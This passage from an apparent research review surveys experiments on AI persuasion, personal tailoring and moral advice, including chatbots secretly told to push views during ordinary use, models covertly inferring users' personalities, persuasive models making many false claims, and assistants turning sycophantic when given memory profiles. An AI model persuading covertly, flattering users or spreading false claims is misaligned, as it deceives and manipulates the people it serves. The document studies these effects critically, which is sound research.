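Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, although the full texts differed. GPT-4 apparently kept the argument and changed its presentation. The result is therefore evidence mainly against tailoring the wording to someone's background, and much weaker evidence against answering an objection that only one person has. Argyle and colleagues warn that harder-to-obtain information might be more effective, or that personal details might matter only between people, because of the bond those details create.

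The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, typically for about nine minutes. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Another was to further train models on successful conversations, together with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political facts about them. In the most elaborate, a second model used all this information to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that reply.

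On average, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalization method added more than 1 point in any experiment. With so many participants, the gain is unlikely to be chance, but the average conversation moved people 9.4 points, more than 20 times as much. Several other changes had much larger effects than personalization.

| Change | Points added |
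|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 (estimated from the trend across models) |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 and 3.60 (for two different models) |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

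Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to use moral reframing, which worked significantly worse than telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. The personal information in these experiments did not include a measure of anyone's moral values, so the models had to guess them. The result doesn't refute the experiments in which researchers matched arguments to known political leanings, but most moral advisors would also have to guess people's values.

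### Persuasion by volume

The most persuasive models were those that gave the most information in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions they tested.

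Some of this information was false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. A model that has to make so many claims probably gets a larger share of them wrong.

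A model that makes more claims may also sound more competent, so a correlation between claims and persuasion doesn't show that the claims did the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the cause. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations and used models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI, instructed to provide information, still beat them by 4.6 points.

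In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

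This is good evidence that the number of claims affects persuasion, although the restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies. The coaching results are consistent with this but add little. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation than before, which should have gained them about half a point at 0.30 points per claim. They gained 1 point, which could be chance.

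The AI's advantage extended to behavior. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

None of this required the AI to know a person's weak points. An advisor could overwhelm the daughter with statistics about falls, dementia and care homes, most of them accurate, without using anything about her, and a rule against tailoring wouldn't prevent that. It is less certain that this would work as well on moral questions, because she can use statistics to estimate how likely her father is to fall again, but not to decide whether her promise still binds her.

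### Wrong guesses and missing reasons

Tailoring has drawbacks that a generic argument avoids, and recent experiments show two of them. The first is that tailoring can get the person wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), 658 Americans in one experiment and 642 in another read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Participants could divide a real ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves.

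Some posts were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others to someone with the opposite profile. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, might see an appeal written for young, left-leaning, nonreligious women. In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones, or about a quarter of a cent more per post.

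People's ratings of the posts by GPT-4.5 are less favorable to tailoring. In the second experiment, they rated the generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the correctly tailored ones 4.93, so tailoring didn't improve the ratings even when it was correct. They rated the wrongly tailored posts only 4.55, but an advisor would rarely be wrong about everything at once, so an ordinary mistake would probably lower the rating less.

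The second drawback is that tailored messages can leave out good reasons. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, ran three experiments with 618 participants in China. In a smartwatch advertisement for people who are artistic and open to new experiences, GPT-4 called the watch "a timepiece of art" and wrote little about what it could do. The version for traditional, down-to-earth people listed health data, calls and payments. When messages were tailored this way, people's personalities predicted which version they preferred for only one of the four combinations of product and trait.

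Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4 to mention the same practical features in every version and vary only the style. With this change, matching worked in nearly every comparison. In a third experiment, which covered subjects from music festivals to disaster relief, it worked in 16 of 18 comparisons. As in most of Matz and colleagues' experiments, though, there was no generic message to compare against.

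Participants as a whole also often preferred one version, such as the outgoing advertisement for a music festival or the warm-hearted appeal for disaster relief. If both introverts and extraverts prefer the outgoing version, tailoring adds nothing under the formula for gains.

A moral advisor could make the same mistake as the smartwatch advertisement. It might use its three sentences to tell an orderly, dutiful daughter about the value of planning ahead, and leave out that her father has fallen three times.

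### Why the results differ

Some of the findings seem to contradict each other because the models knew different things about the people they were talking to. Age and political party are weak clues to what someone will find convincing. Personality scores describe the person more closely but may still have nothing to do with the question being discussed. A person's stated reasons show which argument the model needs to answer.

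One small experiment used a person's momentary state instead of a profile. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put virtual-reality headsets on 24 people, who each had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot also received their heart rate and pupil size, at first without their knowledge. Opinions moved further toward the chatbot's side in those two than in the others, by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. That is nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, far more than the gain from any profile in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

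With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 points on that scale. The comparison is also flawed because only the chatbot that received the measurements was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. That chatbot asked questions in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% for the other, so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive and not by reading them correctly. But this is the only one of these experiments in which the chatbot had information about how the person was reacting at that moment, which is the kind of information an advisor would need to exploit fear or distress.

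The table sorts the experiments by what the model knew and what the researchers measured.

| What the model knew | People's ratings and preferences | Opinions or behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and political facts | Caffier and colleagues: no gain over generic for posts by GPT-4.5 | *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* and Argyle and colleagues: no detectable gain. Salvi and colleagues: inconclusive. Caffier and colleagues: a small gain in one of two experiments |
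| Personality | Matz and colleagues: a gain over generic for one of two products. Simchon and colleagues and Xu and colleagues: matched messages usually did better than mismatched ones | Not measured in these experiments |
| Stated opinion and reasons, in some versions with demographic facts | Not part of the comparison | Hackenburg and colleagues: a gain of 0.43 points |
| Heart rate and pupil size | Wei and colleagues: a gain while people were unaware of the sensing | Wei and colleagues: a gain of 0.57 points out of 7, with 24 people |

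Tailoring to personality has succeeded most clearly in changing how people rate messages. But people can enjoy a message that suits their personality without changing their minds, and Matz and colleagues note that their own effects were weaker when they asked how much people would pay. The large experiments on opinions didn't use personality scores. Neither those experiments nor the ratings show how useful personality is to a persuader.

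The models in all these tests of tailoring are also old, with none more recent than the first half of 2025. The experiments with elite debaters used newer models but didn't test what a profile adds. Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower limit on what models could do with personal data, and a model that understands people better might make fewer of the stereotyped guesses they suspected.

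Another difficulty, more important for moral advice, is that the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to a conversation that already fits the person to some extent. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants typically exchanged seven turns with the model, so they could state their reasons and raise objections whether or not it had received any information beforehand. Even without a profile, they would probably have told the model much of what the simplest one contained.

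They don't show what happens if an advisor can't respond to what its user says. If the daughter objects that she made a promise, even an advisor with no stored information about her can answer the objection. Such answers may partly explain why conversations persuaded better than 200-word messages, but the conversations also lasted longer and left room for more claims. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, though their conversations lasted a few minutes at most. To separate the effects, researchers could compare an ordinary chatbot with one whose replies are equally long and informative but ignore what the person has said.

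### What a small average can hide

An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring makes almost no difference to anyone, or that it makes a large difference to a few people. The table shows four invented populations with this same average.

| Share of people whom tailoring affects strongly | Gain for each of them | Effect on everyone else | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.43 | 0.43 |
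| 1 in 20 | 8.6 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 100 | 43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 10 | 7.9 | −0.4 | 0.43 |

In the last population, tailoring makes the argument slightly less persuasive to most people, perhaps because they find it off-putting, but it nearly doubles the effect of an average conversation on the rest. A company looking at the overall result might think tailoring is harmless.

Researchers can look for such differences by comparing subgroups, but they have to know which ones to compare. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tailored messages moved people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people, while gender, education, party and religion made no significant difference. Argyle and colleagues found that people with different initial views responded similarly to the various kinds of message. Only about 318 people read the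 researchers' tailored message on immigration. If 1 in 20 of them were unusually susceptible, that would be about 16 people, far too few for a reliable comparison.

General persuasiveness is easier to study this way, and it seems to work on nearly everyone. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's advantage over humans was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. The AI's lead is therefore unlikely to come from a few easily influenced people, but these results don't show how giving the AI a profile of each person would change its effect.

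The studies are also limited by who took part and what the models were told about them. Most participants came from online survey panels, and the researchers didn't seek out people who were grieving, lonely or in crisis. Xu and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a history of psychiatric disorder. The models mostly received facts such as age, political party or a personality score. None was told, for example, that a participant blamed herself for letting her mother die alone. A trial that gave a model such information and told it to use the guilt would come much closer to the case that worries supporters of a ban, but an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse it.

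## Can chatbots change moral judgments, and do people notice?

The large persuasion experiments covered political issues such as immigration and NATO, not personal moral questions such as what someone owes her father. Moral judgments could be harder to change than political opinions because people often see them as part of who they are, or easier because facts alone rarely refute a moral argument. Several research teams have tried to change moral judgments with chatbots, and most have succeeded, at least briefly.

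It's less clear whether people notice. A person can know she is talking to a chatbot without realizing that its messages are meant to change her mind, and she can realize that without knowing that they have changed it.

### Advice about trolleys

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer depended on how they worded the question. They then showed one of its answers to Americans who were considering the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, they can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

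People were more likely to approve of the sacrifice after reading advice for it than after reading advice against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed "moral advisor" made little difference.

Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the judgments they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. Since the advice was assigned at random, many of them must have been wrong about how they would have judged without it. They estimated that only 67% of the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

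The analysis covered only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't later identify both the advisor and its advice. They had announced this rule in advance, but it favors attentive readers, so the advice probably had less effect on the people excluded.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, found that participants followed ChatGPT's advice even when it gave no reasons. Reasons did increase conformity in a Russian experiment with 165 people, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged moral dilemmas after hearing unpopular answers from six actors on a video call, from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, or from the same voice with a sentence or two of philosophical explanation. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity,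 the averages were 1.12 for the actors, 1.56 for the voice alone and 1.23 for the voice with reasons. Everyone who heard the reasons heard the same ones, which the researchers had recorded in advance.

### Shifting the balance between rules and outcomes

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change how people reason about many dilemmas. One version of GPT-4o argued from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), and another argued for whatever does the most good overall (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

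How often people accept harm doesn't show why they accept it. Someone who would kill one person to save five may care greatly about the lives saved, or may just be less troubled by killing. The process dissociation method separates these motives with two kinds of dilemma. In ten dilemmas, causing harm leads to a better result overall, so rules against harm conflict with outcomes. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to justify it, so rules and outcomes both count against it.

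The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer with probability *U*. If it doesn't, concern for rules settles it with probability *D*, and if neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

share of harms rejected without a conflict = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

share of harms rejected in a conflict = (1 − *U*) × *D*

*U* is the share rejected without a conflict minus the share rejected in a conflict. *D* is the share rejected in a conflict divided by 1 − *U*. The table shows both calculations for two invented people.

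| | Rejects harm without a conflict | Rejects harm in a conflict | Concern for outcomes (*U*) | Concern for rules (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Anna and Ben both accept harm in half of the conflict dilemmas. Anna does so because the harm achieves something, while Ben often accepts harm that achieves little.

After the conversations, each group leaned toward its own chatbot's way of thinking. The table shows the differences between the groups as Cohen's *d*.

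| | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for rules (higher with the rule-based chatbot) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Concern for outcomes (higher with the outcome-based chatbot) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects for conversations that averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. Lyu and colleagues say the effects decayed only slightly, which is more accurate for the outcome-based chatbot than for the rule-based one. Users of the outcome-based chatbot kept about 81% of their initial shift, compared with about 72% for users of the rule-based chatbot. The gap between the groups in concern for rules shrank by two-fifths.

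But people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases without changing how they reason in general. The second study partly addresses this. It assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to no chatbot, then asked them all about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Compared with people who had no chatbot, users of the rule-based one showed more concern for rules (*d* = 0.77), and users of the outcome-based one showed more concern for outcomes (*d* = 0.67).

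The rule-based chatbot also seemed to make people more reluctant to support new policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The outcome-based chatbot had no such consistent effect. But the researchers inferred the rule-based chatbot's effect from two links, one between the chatbot and people's concern for rules and one between that concern and their policy views. They randomly assigned people to chatbots but couldn't randomly assign their concern for rules, so the second link may partly reflect preexisting differences between people.

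### Persuasion or a drift toward the middle?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a smaller experiment with more everyday cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor work. The 53 participants rated how immoral each of eight acts was, from 1 to 9, then rated it again after a chat. For four of the acts, they discussed the act with a persuasive chatbot for five minutes. For the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

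The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among people who returned two weeks later, ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and 6.81 at the follow-up. Those that started below 5, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The average rating of acts that people hadn't discussed barely changed.

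High ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same thing again, even without any persuasion. Suppose a woman would usually rate the manager's favoritism 6 but happens to give it a 7 today. Next time she will probably give a lower number, because 7 was unusually high for her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued in the direction the rating was likely to move anyway, so it could have looked persuasive even if it had no effect.

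The steady average for the undiscussed acts doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings would tend to offset rises in low ones. One of the study's main measures has a similar flaw. For discussed acts, it counted a change as positive if it went the way the chatbot had argued, whether up or down, but for undiscussed acts it counted only increases as positive. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the persuasion score but largely cancel out in the score for undiscussed acts.

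In a supplementary analysis, the researchers separated the undiscussed acts with high first ratings from those with low ones. Neither set's ratings changed significantly over the few minutes of the conversation, and ratings of the discussed acts moved significantly more, both toward leniency (*p* = 0.045) and toward strictness (*p* = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence for an immediate effect. Regression to the mean probably had little time to appear, since people could still remember their first ratings. However, the only alternative to the chatbot's arguments was small talk, so the comparison can't show whether the arguments changed people's ratings or any five-minute discussion of the act would have done so.

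The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the ratings of undiscussed acts may have fallen to a similar level, in which case the conversation would have made little difference by then. Comparing the change from first to last rating for discussed and undiscussed acts that started equally high would settle this, but the supplement doesn't report that comparison. For the low ratings, the comparison over those two weeks included only about twenty people and was inconclusive. A future study could avoid the problem by randomly assigning which way the chatbot argues.

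### Influence without a recommendation

A chatbot can affect moral thinking without taking a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants could first talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help participants think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The others read a fixed set of considerations that the same models had produced.

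After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal aims, such as their own success, relative to their duties and ties to others. They differed from the readers by 0.37 to 0.51 (Cohen's *d*), but the differences had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The study had no human conversation partners, so talking a problem through with anyone might have the same effect. The result is still a warning for designers who, like Lara, want an advisor that asks questions and has no moral values of its own. If the daughter in the care-home example decided right after such a conversation, even a temporary shift could affect what happened to her father.

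Another conversation may undo some of the influence. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisors in military decisions, found that robots influenced moral choices about as effectively as human advisors did. But people often moved back toward their initial preferences when they received different advice.

### Do people notice?

In the 53-person experiment, nobody asked participants directly whether they noticed the persuasion. The researchers inferred that they hadn't because they found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the one that made small talk. But a person can find a chatbot pleasant and unconvincing and still realize that it is meant to change her mind. It's also unclear what "convincing" means for the small-talk chatbot, which only asked things like whether someone preferred cats.

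The study of ChatGPT as a neutral thinking partner provides somewhat better evidence that people can miss a chatbot's influence. People's opinions of the model didn't predict whose values shifted, so their impressions would have been a poor guide to its influence. Rahman and colleagues also describe earlier research on biased writing assistants in which most users didn't notice that their attitudes had changed, and warnings didn't reduce the effect.

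In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read answers that humans and two older language models gave to moral and other dilemmas. They correctly identified the source 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other, and agreed less with answers they believed were by an AI. However, in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, they agreed more with the answers that were actually by an AI. Participants guessed the source themselves, so they may have attributed the answers they liked to humans. The lower agreement with supposed AI answers therefore doesn't show that labeling an answer as AI would make people resist it.

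Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that did control whether people believed they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening, with what they thought was either a chatbot or a person. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against their view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that they thought arguing was pointless because they believed an AI has no real opinion or can't change the one it has.

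If this also happens with moral questions, it weakens some of the benefits of content tailoring. An advisor can answer the daughter's objection about her promise only if she raises it. If she thinks arguing with software is a waste of time, she may keep the objection to herself and accept an argument that doesn't address it. Banning psychological tailoring wouldn't solve this problem, but having the advisor ask for her objections might.

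### What warnings change

In the three studies that tested warnings about personality-matched political advertisements, participants used a five-point scale to rate how persuasive they found matched advertisements, with and without a warning, and unmatched ones. In the later two studies, the warning said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

| Participants | Unmatched | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning | Estimated effect of warning |
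|---|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 | −0.03 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 | −0.03 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 | −0.06 |

The advantage of a matched advertisement was 0.15 to 0.22 points, and the warning removed between about an eighth and a third of it. Only the largest of the three reductions was statistically significant, and barely so. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* treats all three as practically zero because they fall within 0.126 points of zero. That range is wide enough that a warning could remove 0.12 points, more than half of the advantage, and still count as useless. The studies show that most of the advantage survived, but they don't show that warnings have no effect.

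They also measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether anyone changed their mind. A warned reader can reasonably say an advertisement suits her well and still decide to ignore it. The researchers suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement was right for them.

Wei and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment measured both how persuasive participants found a chatbot and whether their opinions changed. Halfway through, the researchers told the 24 participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. Before that, participants had rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it received these signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Afterward, the difference shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. But the experiment found no clear sign that the signals had become less effective at changing opinions. One participant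 who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

This could mean that disclosure makes people more critical of a chatbot without making them harder to influence. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real drop in the chatbot's influence. The disclosure also always came before the last two conversations, so Wei and colleagues can't separate its effect from the effects of participants growing tired or more familiar with the chatbot.

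How much this matters depends on what counts as manipulation. On Susser and colleagues' account, a clear warning could be enough even if people remain just as easy to persuade, but on Klenk's account, a warning that doesn't reduce the influence solves very little.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic test of covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They designed a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but to raise the subject only when this seemed natural. Other participants used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had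 one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on basic income, these shifts would have changed about 1% and 21% of votes, respectively.

Stealth persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people who received the argument because of the secret instruction. They got a weak version of the argument, since the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a stealth conversation, compared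 with 212 in the open one.

People in the stealth group did notice something, rating the chatbot about 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used and trusted it about as much as others did. People rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher for persuasive intent than an unrelated chat, yet it moved them ten times as much as the stealth conversation did. Recognizing persuasion therefore doesn't make people immune to it. But Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which a brief lesson in AI literacy, or the impression that a chatbot was politically biased, made people harder to persuade.

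The stealth result is less reassuring for moral advice than for politics. The daughter brings up the care home herself and wants to discuss it at length, so an advisor with a hidden aim wouldn't have to wait for an opportunity. Her situation is closer to another part of the same study, in which the researchers paid participants, before the main experiment, to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot secretly either favored social media or gave a balanced view. The biased version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. A hidden aim seems more effective when the user has already chosen the subject.

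### The trial nobody has run

None of these moral experiments measured whether psychological tailoring strengthens a chatbot's influence. The chatbots that Lyu and colleagues used could respond to what people wrote but had no profiles of them. The chatbot in the 53-person experiment had only each person's rating of the act and what they said about it. These studies show that a chatbot can influence moral judgments without psychological tailoring, so banning tailoring wouldn't eliminate that influence.

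No published trial seems to have tested whether an AI's moral arguments change people's moral judgments more when they are psychologically tailored. Matz and colleagues matched speeches on climate action to people's moral foundations, but they measured how participants divided points among the speeches. The experiments on moral reframing used fixed messages about political issues and candidates. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personalized AI persuasion on support for transgender rights, which is partly a moral question but isn't about what the listener herself ought to do. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) examined how invented personalities and political views affect moral judgment and persuasion, but the participants were language models.

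The missing trial would need at least four versions of the same advisor, with replies similar in length and number of factual claims.

| Version | What the advisor uses | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Prepared arguments that ignore what the person says | The effect of the arguments alone |
| Content tailoring | The person's questions, beliefs and objections | What responding to her adds |
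| Content tailoring with her profile | The same, plus her personality and moral values | What psychological tailoring adds |
| Content tailoring with someone else's profile | The same, plus another participant's personality and moral values | Whether the profile has to be accurate |

The last version matters because telling an advisor to use a profile could change its style even if the profile were useless. Wei and colleagues' experiment did not rule this out.

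The trial should also test whether people become better judges, not just whether they agree more. Moral questions have no agreed answers, but researchers can change a fact that nearly everyone considers relevant. For example, an elderly man who refuses to leave home might not understand the danger in one version of a story but fully understand it in another. In both versions, participants would read the facts themselves before the advisor argued for overriding his refusal.

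Suppose the advisor without a profile convinced 60% of people when the man didn't understand and 30% when he did, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a profile raised these figures to 70% and 45%, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The advisor would be more persuasive, but people would be worse at telling the two cases apart. That would support a ban much better than a rise in agreement alone. If the ratio rose instead, that would support the view that psychological tailoring can help people understand.

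To test awareness, the researchers could randomly assign people to learn about the profile before the conversation, after it or only when the study ended. They should ask everyone which conclusion they thought the advisor was steering them toward and what information about them it seemed to have. They could then show people how the advisor had used their profile and ask whether they still stood by their judgment. The answers would provide a way to measure one of the philosophical tests for a suspect change of mind. A follow-up with new dilemmas two weeks later would show whether people had retained more than the memory of a verdict.

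Such a trial would have to be large. The table shows how many people it would need per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two versions, using a two-sided test with a 5% significance threshold.

| Difference (Cohen's *d*) | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | About 390 |
| 0.1 | About 1,570 |
| 0.017 | About 53,000 |

The last row corresponds to the 0.43 points that personalization added in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, assuming a standard deviation of 25. A first trial of moral tailoring couldn't realistically detect an effect that small, but with a few thousand people it could show whether the gain is large enough to matter to an individual user. Measuring people's judgments before the conversation as well as after it would reduce the number of participants needed.

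Invented cases and ordinary personality scores would also make the trial acceptable to an ethics committee, but would leave out the grief and guilt that worry people most. Researchers could study these emotions more safely by having the advisor use such information to protect participants. With a grieving participant's permission, the advisor could mention her loss and point out when grief might be affecting her judgment. Researchers could then test whether she became better at telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones.

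## What assistants in use do with what they know about their users

Most of the chatbots in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds. The assistant the daughter consults at home has no such instructions, and it may do more harm by agreeing with her than by persuading her. If an advisor steered all three siblings toward the care home, they would at least agree with each other. An advisor that confirms what each of them already thinks might tell her that she has done enough and tell the younger brother that his sister is giving up too soon, so that the siblings are more certain of their own views and further from agreement when they meet.

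### How information about a user enters an answer

A language model writes each reply from the text that the software gives it. This text usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, followed by the conversation history and the user's latest message. So when the daughter asks about the care home, the model also receives what she wrote a few minutes earlier about the three falls.

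A memory profile takes more steps. A model may have picked out and saved details from the daughter's earlier chat about a letter, such as "mother died alone, user blames herself". When she later asks about her father, the software either adds the whole profile to the system prompt or searches it for entries that resemble her question and adds only those. Companies disclose little about how they do this.

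The selection can be poor. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found that memory systems retrieved stored details even for questions that had nothing to do with them. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention, relative to their length, as the question itself. (Attention is the weight a model gives each piece of its input.)

A model can also infer traits that the user never mentioned. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot, then asked GPT-4 to estimate their Big Five scores from the transcripts. The table compares the estimates with the participants' questionnaire answers.

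| What the chatbot's instructions were | Average correlation with the questionnaire | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality without revealing it | 0.443 | About 20% |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | About 5% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | About 1% |

People found the chatbot that was secretly assessing their personalities as natural and pleasant as the one that was getting to know them. A company could therefore collect personality profiles without annoying anyone. But a short exchange with an ordinary assistant reveals very little about personality. And because the researchers asked GPT-4 for its estimates, the experiment doesn't show that assistants make or use such estimates unprompted.

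Other traits are easier to guess. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compared what ChatGPT logs, Google searches and YouTube histories revealed about 212 people in India. ChatGPT logs were the best source for education, age and voting preference, with scores of 0.78, 0.54 and 0.52 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. The other sources revealed more about gender, religion and income.

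None of this guesswork is necessary for the daughter's most sensitive point, because she told the assistant about her mother herself.

### Memory and agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students in the United States, who averaged about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" In all ten, the forum's members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

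Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about a user, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile drawn from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
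| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cleared the user of any fault about three times in four. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer and the conversation history did not, so the instruction may explain much of the difference between the two. Part of the effect has little to do with who the user is. Some models became more agreeable after receiving unrelated conversations with no information about the user, by as much as 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, and how accurately a model had described a student's personality made no detectable difference.

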